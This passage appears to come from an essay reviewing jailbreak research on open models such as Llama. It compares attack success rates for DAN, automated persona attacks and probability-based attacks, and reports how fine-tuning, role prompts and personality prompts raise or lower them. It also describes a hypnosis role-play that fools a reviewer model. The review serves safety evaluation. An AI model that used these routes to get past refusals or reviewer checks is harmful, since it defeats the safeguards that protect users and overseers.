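In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on harmless material about maths, engineering, law and cybersecurity. They then attached five fixed prompts, including a DAN prompt and a short role-play instruction, to harmful requests. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) used automated attacks that adjust their prompts to the target. The table also includes the results Li and colleagues obtained before their persona training.

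| Prompts | ASR on Llama-3.1-8B | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Five fixed prompts, including DAN, after harmless fine-tuning | 6.8% to 12.4% | Vennemeyer and colleagues |
| Jailbreak prompts that people shared in 2023 | 13.3% | Li and colleagues |
| Personas found by automated search | 30.2% | Li and colleagues |
| Automated attack that reworks human-written prompts | 54% | Park and colleagues |
| Automated attack that uses the model's word probabilities | 90% | Park and colleagues |

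Old prompts succeeded least often and newly made ones most often. The groups used different requests and judges, so small differences in the table mean little, but the difference between 12% and 54% is probably too large for that to explain. Researchers can also run an open model without a developer's filter, so both the protection and its gaps probably come from the weights.

The table doesn't separate a prompt's age from how closely it was tuned to a model. The automated attacks in the last two rows were tuned to their targets, whereas DAN's writers had never seen Llama. The attack with an ASR of 54% starts from human-written jailbreaks, so its prompts are closer to reworded old ones than to new characters. Only the personas from automated search are mainly new characters, and Li and colleagues selected them for their success on some model. Their ASR is a little more than twice that of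 the 2023 prompts. This is some evidence of narrow protection, but much weaker than the bottom of the table suggests.

Later models in the same family were not consistently safer either. Under the strongest attack, Park and colleagues measured an ASR of 2% for Llama-2-7B and 14% for Llama-2-13B, while the 2024 models Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B had ASRs of 88% and 90%. If Meta's patches had accumulated into general protection, the 2024 models should have done better than the two from 2023.

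Protection can also weaken when nobody is attacking the model. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the DAN prompt succeeded more often as they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on more maths problems, especially with two common training methods. A company that adapts an open model to its own work could undo part of a patch by accident. But the effect seems modest. Attack success on the maths data, averaged over all five attacks and all amounts of training, was 8.5% and 9.1% for these two methods, lower than for three of the other four methods. The paper's ranking of the methods appears mainly with the largest amounts of training.

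Vennemeyer and colleagues also gave the fine-tuned models questionnaires that measure narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy, to test their character. One training method, which penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour, left the scores almost unchanged. Yet on the maths data it had the highest average ASR of the six methods, at 11.5%. If a model's refusals depended mainly on keeping the assistant's character intact, we would expect the method that best preserved that character to have the lowest ASR. But the questionnaires cover only a few traits, so the assistant may have changed in ways they missed.

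### Ordinary roles

Developers who build products on a chatbot often give it a role, such as translator or maths teacher. These roles aren't jailbreaks, but a patch tested only on the default assistant may work less well when the assistant has one.

Park and colleagues tested this by changing only the system prompt. They generated each jailbreak against a model with its default settings, then sent the same text to the same model with a role assigned. Without a jailbreak, no model answered any harmful request, whether or not it had a role, so the roles only changed how well the models withstood an attack.

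One part of the study used 50 requests and 15 role prompts that people had shared online. With the default settings, the attack succeeded on 7 requests (14%). The philosophy tutor role raised this the most, to 32 (64%), and the performance engineer role (someone who makes software run faster) lowered it the most, to 2 (4%). The decrease is small enough to be noise, but the increase is not.

The starting rate of 14% matches that of Llama-2-13B under the attack that uses word probabilities, so these figures seem to describe one model and one attack. Park and colleagues studied variation across models and attacks with a different set of prompts, which gave the models five personality traits. They tested these prompts on seven open models from 2023 and 2024, with three attacks.

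The same trait had very different effects. On Llama-2-7B, a conscientious personality raised the ASR of one attack from 2% to 58%, raised that of a second by 4 points, and left that of a third unchanged. On Llama-3.1-8B, the most protective personality lowered one attack's ASR from its default of 54% to 2%. A developer therefore can't list some characters as safe and others as dangerous without specifying the model and the attack.

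Park and colleagues report that in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one of the five personalities raised the ASR above the default. Chance alone would produce nearly the same count. If the default and the five personalities were equally likely to have the highest ASR, we would expect some personality to beat the default in five-sixths of the combinations, or about 17.5 of the 21. The size of the changes is therefore better evidence than their number on whether roles weaken safety.

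To separate the effect of the character from that of its wording, the researchers wrote ten paraphrases of each personality prompt and ran them on Llama-2-13B with one attack. Personality explained 73.5% of the variation in ASR. But the paraphrases averaged a higher ASR than the original wording for all five personalities, so testing only the original prompts would have underestimated the risk. For the agreeable personality, ASR was 6% with the original wording and averaged 18.4% with the paraphrases.

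These are older models, and most of the pressure to comply came from the attacks. Still, the results show that a model can refuse every plain request in every role, yet vary greatly between roles in how often it refuses under attack, a difference that baseline ASR would not reveal.

### New personas and a second character

Counting refusals can underestimate a model's safety. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that new, automatically evolved personas cut refusal rates by 50–70% across several chatbots, but used alone they raised the share of harmful answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini by less than 8 percentage points. These two models often stopped refusing without giving the harmful content. The share of harmful answers is therefore the better measure for a test of old and new personas.

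In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) trained open models to take on a second character, which reviews the main character's answers and reports misbehaviour. They then used DAN, which they call an "older jailbreak technique", and a newer technique in a test where an automated attacker tried to get a harmful answer past the reviewer.

The reviewer never approved a harmful answer in 30 attempts aimed only at the main character. When the attacker aimed at the reviewer, it succeeded after an average of four attempts, mostly through a role-play about hypnosis. An attack on one character did not automatically carry over to the other, which is what we would expect if refusals and similar habits belong partly to particular characters.

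The researchers then tried something like a patch by adding to the reviewer's opening words a short statement that it was being jailbroken. With this addition, the attacker failed to fool a Qwen reviewer in 50 attempts, but it still fooled a Gemma reviewer after about four attempts on average, whichever wording the researchers tried. The same patch can therefore protect one model well and another hardly at all. This is only indirect evidence about chatbots, because Dietz and colleagues don't give a separate success rate for DAN and a reviewer's verdict is not the same as a refusal.

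### Filters, reasoning and leaked prompts

If a recent model resists both old and new personas, accumulated patches are only one possible reason, because developers changed several other things between 2023 and 2026.

Filters are the most obvious complication, because they can make the underlying model look better or worse at generalising than it is. AISI credits part of the recent progress to monitoring such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, models that screen conversations. A filter that checks answers for harmful content will stop old and new personas alike, even if the model's refusal training is narrow. A filter that mainly recognises known prompts will stop the old personas and create a gap, even if the model would have refused both. The tests on open models avoid this problem, but these models are smaller and mostly older than those in commercial chatbots.

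Reasoning is another possible explanation. AISI also mentions OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. This might work against personas that no patch covered, because the model can consider the request before it answers in character. Low success rates for new personas would then reflect a new training method and be weak evidence of what earlier patches achieved. DeepSeek R1 shows that reasoning alone isn't enough, so any benefit probably comes from training the model to reason about whether it should refuse.

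Test prompts may also leak into training data. This is likely for old personas such as DAN, and a new persona in a published test set stops being new once a developer trains on it. If training has already blocked 120 of a tester's 200 supposedly new personas, and the other 80 work 20% of the time, the average ASR is only 8%.

The harmful requests used in tests can also leak into training data. Park and colleagues took their 50 requests from AdvBench, a public collection that jailbreak researchers have used since 2023, and Llama-3.1-8B refused all of them when asked plainly. In tests by Li and colleagues, the same model answered 12.5% of the plain requests in HarmBench, another public collection. Training on AdvBench could explain the difference, but AdvBench's requests may also be more blatant, and the two groups judged answers differently. A model that has learned to refuse particular requests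 would refuse them under any persona, so testing it on those requests would overstate how well it resists personas when the requests are new.

The effect of a leaked prompt depends on which stage of training it enters. The Evil prompt had been public for two years when DeepSeek released R1, so R1's pretraining text very likely included the prompt or discussions of it, but R1 still complied. Text about a jailbreak teaches a model that the jailbreak exists, but only refusal training gives it an example of refusing it.
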